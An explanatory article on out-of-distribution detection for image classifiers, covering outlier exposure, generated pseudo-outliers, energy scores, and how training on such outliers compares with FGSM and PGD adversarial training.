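# Training on generated outliers as implicit adversarial training for out-of-distribution robustness

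## What is a pseudo-outlier, and what is it meant to fix?

A pseudo-outlier is an artificial input that belongs to none of the classes a classifier knows, generated to train that classifier. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples and works best on new inputs from the same source, called in-distribution (ID) data. In use, it also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source, and it often misclassifies them with high confidence. One remedy is to train the network on its normal task with real examples while also training it to assign equal probability to every class when the input is a pseudo-outlier.

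Many of these methods are designed to generate samples that are hard for the current model, because they lie close to its training data or in places where it is wrongly confident. Training on them is loosely adversarial, although it lacks the separate attack used in standard adversarial training, which makes small changes to labelled examples. "Implicit adversarial training" is a convenient but nonstandard name for this.

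### Confidence about something unknown

A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits must divide its probability among those three classes even when the photograph shows an airplane. The network computes one number, called an output or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the three outputs into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of all three. These probabilities always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

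That would still allow an even split, but the split is often lopsided because training rewards only features that tell the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a two-class version of the example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network that has learned cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither. For example, if pointed ears raise the cat output, a pointed tail fin may raise it too. The exponential then magnifies a modest lead. Outputs of 4, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.965, and outputs of 8, 0 and 0 give it 0.999.

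Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

ReLU networks, a very common type, consist of units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so the whole network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. The outermost pieces stretch to infinity, and on them the outputs change in proportion to distance, so the lead of the largest output over the others grows without limit. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes on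 the outermost piece in that direction. The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded.

### Two kinds of shift, two tasks

The airplane is an example of semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the network was not trained to recognize. A blurred or cartoon dog is an example of covariate shift, where the appearance changes but the classes and correct labels stay the same. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes covariate shift as a change in only the input distribution, P(X), and semantic shift as a change in the label distribution, P(Y), which also changes P(X).

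OOD detection means flagging the airplane as belonging to no known class, while OOD generalisation means still answering "dog" for the blurred dog. Pseudo-outliers are normally used for detection. They have no correct label among the known classes, so the network can learn from them to reject an input but not how to label one. Training on them therefore does not necessarily improve accuracy on blurred dogs.

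Researchers disagree about whether a detector should also flag the blurred dog. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, count it as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Many detectors fail by that standard. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods rely so heavily on appearance that they easily mistake covariate-shifted in-distribution images for outliers. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), however, tests detectors on medical and industrial images and includes ordinary visual artefacts among the things they should flag. That seems reasonable for a hospital, which may well want a person to look at a spoiled scan. For classifiers in general, OOD detection usually targets semantic shift.

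Outliers also differ in how hard they are to detect. For the pet classifier, a fox would be near OOD because it closely resembles the ID data, and the airplane would be far OOD. Zhang and colleagues divide outliers by content for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. They count photographs of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes cover too much for similarity to be a useful criterion, so the researchers sorted its outlier collections by how badly existing detectors did on them, which makes near OOD on ImageNet harder to detect partly by definition.

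### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. A higher score means a more unusual input. Engineers can set the threshold without any outliers, for instance at the value that lets 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs through.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. It is the probability of the predicted class, and a low value counts as a warning. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

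$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Here *f_k(x)* is the output for class *k*, *K* is the number of classes and the logarithm is natural. The energy should be low for ID data and high for OOD data. Suppose the outputs are (8, 0, 0) for an ordinary cat and (1, 1, 1) for the airplane. The energies are about −8.0 and −2.1, so any threshold between them separates the two.

In this case the softmax probabilities, 0.999 and 0.333, would have worked just as well. The energy score helps when the probabilities can't distinguish two inputs. Outputs of (3, −5, −5) and (8, 0, 0) give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every output doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but their energies are −3.0 and −8.0. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, in which a CIFAR-10 test image and a photograph of a house number had maximum probabilities of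 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy is expected to be low on ID data because ordinary training raises the output of the correct class, and the largest output dominates the sum used to compute the energy. Trained networks tend to have an energy gap between ID and OOD data, but the training loss does not enforce it. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding a constant to every output for an input would change that input's energy without changing the loss.

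Researchers grade a detector with two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can do well on one and poorly on the other. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.9% but an FPR95 of 51% for the maximum softmax probability, averaged over six outlier collections. The energy score lowered the FPR95 to 33% but hardly changed the average AUROC, and on pictures of textures the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

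A misleading confidence can still be useful, because a detector only needs to rank in-distribution inputs above outliers, which is what AUROC measures. The digit network that was 91% confident about noise was even more confident about most real digits, and its AUROC on that noise was 90%. On harder data, the ranking fails too. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that scores computed from the outputs, including energy, had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

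FPR95 figures are not always comparable across papers because the metric is defined in different ways. Some benchmarks, including OpenOOD v1.5, treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

### Outlier exposure

All of these scores take the network as ordinary training left it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training instead. In outlier exposure the network sees a set of outliers while it learns, and the loss has two parts:

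$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on ID data, which is small when the network gives the correct class *y* a high probability. The second part is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, in which every class has probability 1/*K*, and the network's probabilities for an outlier *x′*. It differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution only by the constant log *K*, so reducing one reduces the other. λ is the weight of the second part, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

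Suppose a network with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is −(log 0.91 + 9 log 0.01)/10, or 4.15. The lowest possible value is log 10, or 2.30, reached when every class gets 0.1. The difference, 1.85, is the KL divergence. Each training step pushes a class's logit in proportion to the gap between that class's probability and 0.1, so it pushes the leading logit down with a weight of 0.81 and each of the others up with a weight of 0.09.

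The logarithm is necessary, though some published formulas omit it, including the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023). Without it, the sum is over the probabilities themselves, which always add up to one, so the second part would be a constant and the network could learn nothing from it.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR-10 from a large set of small web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. Ten more epochs of training with these outliers raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 89.3% to 97.8%. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, and some were quite unlike them. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers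 became better at detecting emojis.

An alternative is to add a reject class, an extra output for "none of the known classes", which an ordinary softmax lacks. Li and colleagues call this the most natural repair, but in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues it was less competitive than a network with the ordinary classes and the loss above.

Outlier exposure can also damage generalisation. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with real photographs from other classes as outliers. The second was better at detecting most kinds of semantic shift, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images was more than 10% lower, and it also lost accuracy on ordinary ID images. Their explanation is that a network trained to be uncertain about a large and varied set of pictures also becomes uncertain about unusual pictures of the classes it was trained to recognise,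 such as a blurred dog. The comparison used only one pair of networks and one outlier set, so the size of the loss may differ in other cases, but the mechanism is plausible wherever the outliers resemble shifted ID data.

### The trouble with real outliers

Someone has to collect outliers before a model can train on them. The web has plenty for everyday photographs, but other fields have no comparable source. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of monitoring machines by sound, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful but recordings of defective ones are scarce because defects are rare. Collected outliers also have to be checked for examples of the classes the model should recognize, because any cat left among them would teach a pet classifier to be unsure about cats.

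The deeper difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which outliers a network will meet in use. Collected outliers are only stand-ins, or surrogate outliers, and Wang and colleagues argue that a network trained on them may remain overconfident about other kinds. Li and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small experiment. They trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples for the reject class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

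How much this matters depends on the collection. The emoji result shows that training outliers need not resemble the later ones, provided they are varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved. The method works least well on near OOD. *BootOOD* (2025) points out that even a carefully chosen collection may miss the task's fine distinctions. For example, a million pictures of landscapes and furniture may do little to help a pet classifier flag a fox as an outlier.

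Generating outliers from in-distribution (ID) data avoids the need to collect real ones. The ID data are already available and contain information about where the known classes end. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, survey methods that start from ID data for this reason. These methods train an image generator, sample points among the network's internal features or alter the training images. Some later methods combine generated outliers with real ones, so they still require collecting real outliers.

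Generating outliers does not by itself remove the mismatch, because a pseudo-outlier is also a stand-in for unseen inputs, and it can be a poor one. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the simplest method, distorting images with noise and using the results as outliers. The network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

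## How does this differ from adversarial training against perturbations?

Adversarial training usually means a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets them wrong, though a person would hardly notice the change. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the defence trains the network to keep classifying it as one. A pseudo-outlier shows no known class, so the network should be trained to assign low confidence to every class. Both kinds of training involve finding inputs that the current network handles badly.

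Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up across an input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this for an output that is a weighted sum of the input's values. If an attacker can change each of *n* values by at most ε, the strongest attack adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. This raises the output by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range) raise the output by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift it by about 0.02. The paper argued that deep networks, though more complicated than weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

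### An attack inside the training loop

Explicit adversarial training attacks the network's own training examples while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *L* for the loss, *y* for the correct label and δ for the change to the input *x*. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

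The meaning of the bound ε depends on how one measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, so it permits a large change to a few pixels if the others hardly change. A bound of 1 therefore permits quite different changes under the two norms.

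The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so researchers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether raising each input value would raise or lower the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. This would be the best attack if the loss rose in a straight line across the allowed region. Since it often bends, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

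$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection Π brings the result back inside the bound. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Ten steps of PGD need ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every training batch.

PGD can still miss the worst case. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If the true maximum loss is small, no change within the bound can fool the network on that input. But the loss stays far from zero on hard tasks. For example, their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks.

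Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. In a test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. They described adversarial training as a search for hard examples among noisy ones.

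Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training against perturbations to active learning, in which a person labels new examples that the model selects. In adversarial training, a rule replaces the person and gives each perturbed example the label of the nearby real example. The rule is safe as long as ε is too small to change what the picture shows.

### The two kinds of training side by side

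Implicit adversarial training keeps the idea of hard examples but changes where they come from and what the network should answer.

| | Explicit adversarial training | Implicit adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What picks the hard sample | An attack on each labelled example, such as FGSM or PGD | A generator, a sampling rule or a search for misplaced confidence |
| Distance from real data | At most ε from one particular example | No fixed limit, though many methods aim close to the ID data |
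| Target | The example's original label | Equal probability for every class, or a reject class |
| Failure it addresses | Misclassifying a slightly altered input from a known class | Being confident about an input from no known class |

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on both problems, defines the two goals formally. A classifier *f* is robust at *x* if *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ within the bound. An OOD detector *g* should return 1 for an ID input and 0 for anything else. Robustness therefore requires *f*'s output to stay constant near an input, while OOD detection requires *g*'s output to change somewhere beyond the ID data. The survey accordingly classes adversarial examples as a malicious form of covariate shift.

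Implicit training also labels its samples by rule, treating everything the generator produces as an outlier. This label is wrong if a sample is too close to the in-distribution data, whereas the label copied in adversarial training is wrong if the perturbation moves the sample too far from the original. If cats are an in-distribution class, a convincing generated cat does the same harm as a real cat left among collected outliers.

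The two goals can also conflict when an ID image and a pseudo-outlier are less than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is then within ε of both, so attacking both during training could give that image two different targets. With an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, this happens only if all corresponding pixel values in the two images differ by less than 16 brightness levels. Photographs of different objects would rarely be that similar, but a pseudo-outlier made by slightly altering a training image could be.

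### Where the word "implicit" comes from

The idea behind the name comes from two papers that use "implicit" in different senses. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier together with a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. The classifier's loss was essentially the one that outlier exposure later used with collected outliers. They added a term for "(implicitly) generating most effective training samples". These samples emerge as the two networks train together, rather than being specified in advance.

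Lee and colleagues' generator, however, is trained adversarially against a third network, the discriminator, and not really against the classifier. Its loss rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real training data and images for which the classifier's prediction is already uncertain. The samples are hard for the classifier because they resemble ID data, and no part of the generator's loss rewards images that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence.

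In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) use "implicit" for the robustness they expect from such training. Their discriminator is also the OOD detector, so a generator that learns to fool it must produce outliers that the detector accepts as normal. They argue that these outliers are already adversarial examples and need no further attack. "Adversarial" describes this method better than it describes Lee and colleagues' method, because here the generator is trained against the detector itself.

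This argument assumes an ideal generator, but a real one may find only a few ways to fool the detector, or fall behind as the detector improves. PGD searches around a given input for the worst point it can find, but a generator doesn't search around its samples. Even when a sample fools the detector, a small change to it might fool the detector more thoroughly. Training on generated outliers therefore lacks the guarantee that a small maximum loss provides in explicit adversarial training.

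### Methods that combine the two

Some methods attack outliers as well as ID data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe one called ALOE, which trains on real outliers with this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x'+\delta, \mathcal{U})\right]$$

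Here 𝒰 is the uniform target, and λ is again the weight of the outlier part. The second attack searches for the small change to an outlier *x′* that makes the network most confident, and training then lowers that confidence. The target can stay the same because an airplane with a few altered pixels is still not a cat, dog or rabbit. This method extends explicit adversarial training to collected outliers and uses no generator.

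Azizmalayeri and colleagues train on ID data, real outliers and generated outliers, but attack only the first two. They also tried attacking generated outliers in a two-dimensional toy problem. Attacking the real outliers tightened the decision boundary around the ID data, which gave some protection against altered outliers, but attacking the generated ones did not. They suggest this is because the generated points changed in every epoch, which made the adversarial goal unattainable. However, those points were random rather than produced by a generator trained to fool the detector, so the toy problem gives little evidence about whether a trained generator's samples are already adversarial.

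In a further variant, Wang and colleagues perturb the network's weights instead of its inputs while training on real outliers. They call the effect "implicit outlier transformation", using "implicit" in yet another sense.

### Does explicit training help detection by itself?

In the experiments, explicit adversarial training on ID data alone has little effect on OOD detection when the training is weak and clearly harms it when the training is strong. Such training makes a network less sensitive to meaningless details, so one might have expected it to improve detection.

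*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with ones trained adversarially under an ℓ∞ bound of 8 brightness levels. One detector, ODIN, uses the maximum softmax probability after rescaling the network's outputs and slightly adjusting its input. With adversarial training, its FPR95 on unaltered ImageNet photographs rose from 24.7% to 72.8%. For outlier exposure, FPR95 on the same photographs rose from 31.1% to 68.6%, and the detector went from rejecting all images of random noise to accepting more than 90% of them.

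The researchers also mapped the networks' internal features in two dimensions. In the ordinary network, CIFAR-10 images formed groups clearly separate from the outliers, but after adversarial training the two overlapped considerably. Such maps can distort distances, but the detection results agree with this one. The FPR95 of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the known classes, rose from 7.3% to 46.0% on ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits it hardly changed, from 8.9% to 9.4%, so the damage also depends on the outliers.

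Song and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because adversarial training did make the detectors harder to attack. The share of attacked ImageNet photographs that got past ODIN fell from 100% to 49.2% after the training. That figure probably overstates the protection, since 72.8% of the photographs got through without any attack. An attacker who wanted only to get past the detector would have done better to leave the images alone, but this attack also had to push each image towards a chosen class.

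The effect of adversarial training on out-of-distribution detection depends heavily on the size of the perturbations. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, adversarially trained with different ℓ2 bounds. Small bounds had only a slight effect on detection, but at a bound of 1, the error rate of detection by maximum softmax probability was 15.32 percentage points higher than with the normally trained network.

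That error rate covers more than OOD detection, because it counts a mistake whenever the detector accepts an image the network misclassifies or rejects one the network classifies correctly. Four of the eight test collections contained unfamiliar classes, while the other four contained ImageNet classes, including corrupted and stylised versions. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal images, so some of the increase may come from the detector having more misclassified images to reject.

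*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is a newer study that isolates detection better. It tested 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways and averaged each network's AUROC over 21 detectors and eight outlier collections. The control, trained with a perturbation bound of zero, averaged about 89%. The average fell to about 86% with an ℓ2 bound of 1, 80% with a bound of 3 and 74% with a bound of 5. With an ℓ∞ bound of 8 brightness levels, it was about 71%. None of the adversarially trained networks beat the control.

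These bounds are small. An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image with values between 0 and 1, alters each value by less than one brightness level. Yet accuracy on normal ImageNet images also fell, from about 76% in the control to 71% at a strength of 1 and 56% at 5, so it is hard to tell how much of the worse detection comes from robustness itself and how much from the network being a poorer classifier.

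Krumpl and colleagues point out that adversarial training compresses the gaps between a network's outputs. This makes sense, because a network that must keep its prediction constant around every training image has less room to become very confident at the image itself. Its scores for ID inputs then move closer to its scores for outliers. Consistent with this, detection worsened steeply with confidence-based scores, such as the maximum softmax probability, but only modestly with scores based on distances between features.

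Explicit adversarial training on ID data also gives the network no examples of what it should reject. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) gives this as the reason adversarially trained classifiers remain easy to fool about whether an input is an outlier. *HALO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a toy problem with two known classes and two regions of outliers, where a detector could resist every allowed attack, but only if training included attacks on both the ID data and the outliers. Such training may reduce ordinary detection performance less than Song and colleagues' results suggest. In novelty detection, a closely related task, *RODEO* (2025), which exposes a detector to adaptive outliers, reports an average score of 83.7% on unattacked inputs, compared with 86.5% for a competing method whose score collapses under attack.

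Worse detection does not imply worse accuracy under covariate shift. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), adversarially trained networks were the most accurate on all but one of the shifted medical datasets.

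## Why place the outliers near the boundary?

The space of possible outliers is far too large to fill with training examples. Most methods therefore place their pseudo-outliers near a boundary, in the hope that what the network learns there will carry over to inputs further away. "Boundary" has two meanings in this research, and they can refer to quite different places.

### Two meanings of "boundary"

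The support boundary is the edge of the region that contains the ID data, and the decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's predicted class changes. Suppose each picture is a point on a plane, with cats centred on (−10, 0) and dogs on (10, 0), and nearly all of them within 3 units of their centre. The support boundary is then two circles of radius 3, and the decision boundary is a vertical line halfway between them. The point (−10, 4) is 1 unit outside the cats' circle but 10 units from the decision boundary, whereas (0, 0) is on the decision boundary but 7 units from either circle.

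Both points would make acceptable outliers because the classes are far apart. If the centres were at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the circles would overlap and the decision boundary would run through the data. A point just past the boundary would then be an ordinary dog, not an outlier.

Real data rarely have a sharp edge, so researchers often define one by density. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) treats an input as OOD if its density under the ID distribution is at most β, with β chosen so that 5% of ID data fall below it and are wrongly rejected. If the cats and dogs above follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, this rule shrinks the circles to a radius of 2.45.

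*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) showed that using a density threshold to detect outliers implicitly treats them as uniform random noise. Ranking inputs by their density *p* gives the same order as ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID data from such noise, because the classifier's output, *p*/(*p* + *c*) for some constant *c*, rises with *p*. Photographs differ from noise in so many ways that learning to tell the two apart is little help in recognising photographs of unfamiliar objects.

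Lee and colleagues' generator targets the support boundary. Other methods approach the boundary one class at a time. For instance, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes fitting a Gaussian to the network's internal features for each class and sampling from its tails. If two classes are close, the tail of one can still reach into the other.

In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead target the decision boundary between known classes. They move the features of a training image in small steps that raise the loss, much like PGD but without a bound, and count the steps until the predicted class changes. They select the features that need the fewest steps, push them slightly further, and turn the results into images. Their reason is that sampling from low-density regions does not guarantee features near a decision boundary.

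The risk is that a point past the cat–dog boundary is simply a dog. If that happened often, accuracy on the known classes should suffer, but it changed little in tests. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0% on CIFAR-100 and rose from 87.6% to 87.9% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### The case for closeness

Lee and colleagues illustrated the benefit of nearby outliers with two classes of points drawn from Gaussian distributions on a plane. They first trained a small network to be unconfident on 100 outliers scattered outside the ID data over the whole space, a square running from −50 to 50 on both axes. The network remained overconfident in regions close to the data. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only where the ID data lay. It was unconfident even outside the smaller square, where it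 had seen no outliers.

The large square has 6.25 times the area of the small one, so only about 16 of its 100 outliers would land near the data. Lee and colleagues expected a larger sample from the whole square to work as well, which makes placing outliers near the data a matter of efficiency. In *d* dimensions, matching the density of the smaller region takes 2.5<sup>*d*</sup> times as many outliers. That is about 9,500 times as many in ten dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. However, the space near the data also becomes too large to fill as *d* grows, so placing outliers there only reduces the problem.

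Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) proved a version of the argument for a simple model in *ATOM*. Their training method uses real outliers and explicitly attacks them, but the reasoning about distance applies more widely. In the model, the ID data follow a Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, and the detector accepts inputs inside a ball whose centre it has to estimate. Without outliers, the number of ID examples it needs grows as *d*/γ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures the margin between ID and OOD data. Outliers that closely surround the data reduce this to *d*/γ⁴.

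The number of outliers the proof requires grows exponentially with γ⁴, but it is much smaller, proportional to *d*/γ², if the outliers are spread evenly around the data. Spreading the outliers evenly therefore matters, as well as placing them near the boundary.

Outliers can also be too close. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) warns that very close outliers can limit accuracy on the known classes, while distant ones let the classifier's decision boundary expand until it includes OOD data.

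Chen and colleagues measured how distance from the boundary affects detection. In each round of training they drew 400,000 images from a large web collection, sorted them by the current network's outlier score, and trained on a block of 100,000. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 was 44.4% when they used the hardest quarter, the images with the lowest scores. It was 26.9% when they skipped the hardest eighth and used the next quarter, and 38.6% when they used the easiest quarter. The web collection contains near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures, which end up among the hardest images. For a classifier of house numbers, which have little in common with the collection, the hardest quarter worked best.

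### Does low confidence spread outwards?

Boundary outliers can only protect against distant inputs if low confidence near the boundary spreads to regions without training outliers. Lee and colleagues offered this as an intuition, writing that the effect "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued that the opposite is likely in ReLU networks, building on Hein and colleagues' theorem that such networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data in almost every direction.

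The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin. Each of the network's finitely many linear pieces covers a convex region, so a line that leaves a region can never re-enter it. After finitely many crossings the line must stay in one region for good. From then on, the output for class *k* at distance *t* is *a<sub>k</sub>* + *b<sub>k</sub>t*. If class 1 has the largest slope, its probability is

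$$p_1(t) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq 1} e^{(a_k-a_1)-(b_1-b_k)t}}$$

Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as *t* grows, so the probability approaches 1. Only an exact tie for the largest slope prevents this.

An outlier at the edge may not help, as a network with two classes and outputs *x* and 0 shows. At *x* = 0 both classes have a probability of 0.5, which is what training on an outlier there rewards. But the outlier doesn't constrain the slopes of the outputs, so the confidence still rises to 0.73 at *x* = 1 and 0.99995 at *x* = 10. Dividing both outputs by 10, a common way to soften a network's probabilities, only moves the point where the confidence reaches 0.99995 to *x* = 100.

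Vernekar and colleagues tested this on two Gaussian classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They trained a network with outliers placed close around both classes, then tested it on outliers from the whole square between −50 and 50. The network was highly confident about many of the distant outliers. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units and input dimensions. Networks with sigmoid units, whose values are bounded, were wrongly confident about fewer outliers.

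Outlier placement could plausibly explain why this result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' result with the smaller square, though neither experiment tested this. Lee and colleagues filled a square, so their network was trained on outliers at many distances from the data. If two outputs are equal at two points on a line within one linear piece, they are equal all along that part of the line. Outliers at several distances can therefore keep the outputs' slopes close together, whereas a thin ring of outliers around the data may not.

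The growth in confidence also depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data, because its outputs are sums of bumps centred on training examples and every bump fades to zero with distance.

### Images have limits

The theorem concerns unlimited distance, so it applies less directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The experiment is still relevant because the false confidence appeared inside a finite square. High confidence only requires one output to exceed the others by a large enough margin, which can happen before the inputs reach their limits.

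Hein and colleagues tested this on images. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. Most of the results were no longer valid images, so they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the corrected images. For networks trained on three other datasets, that share was between 98.7% and 99.9%.

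They then trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, using an explicit PGD attack to make each image as misleading as possible. For CIFAR-10, the share of confident mistakes in the same test fell to 3.4%. When the pixel values had no limit, however, the network still reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 45.3. For house numbers, half of the images still received high confidence. Training can thus remove much of the problem within the permitted range, but these outliers were noise from across that range rather than from the edge of the data.

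### Closing the region with a reject class

Vernekar and colleagues proposed adding a reject class and training the network to assign the boundary outliers to it. Some class will usually have the largest slope on each outermost piece. If that is always the reject class, growing confidence is harmless because the network becomes more confident in rejecting the input. In the example with outputs *x* and 0, suppose the reject class has the output 2|*x*| − 6, which two ReLU units can produce. At *x* = 1, its probability is only 0.005, and the first class keeps its 0.73. At *x* = 10, the probability of rejection is 0.98, and at *x* = −10 it is above 0.99999. The network now chooses a known class only in the closed region from −3 to 6.

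A network with a reject class can plausibly learn to reject distant outliers from training outliers near the boundary. Training requires the reject output to be low on in-distribution data and higher than every other output just outside it. The reject output therefore rises relative to the others as inputs move outward, and it keeps rising for as long as the network stays linear. Training for equal probabilities on outliers only requires the class outputs to be equal near the boundary, so they may differ farther out. In the test with boundary outliers, the network with a reject class classified the distant outliers correctly.

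Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy isn't guaranteed to work. If the outliers leave part of the boundary uncovered, a known class may keep the largest slope in that direction. Lee and colleagues had also tried a reject class and found it worse than equal probabilities, which Vernekar and colleagues attribute to gaps in the generator's coverage. A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), therefore generates two categories of outlier to cover the whole boundary.

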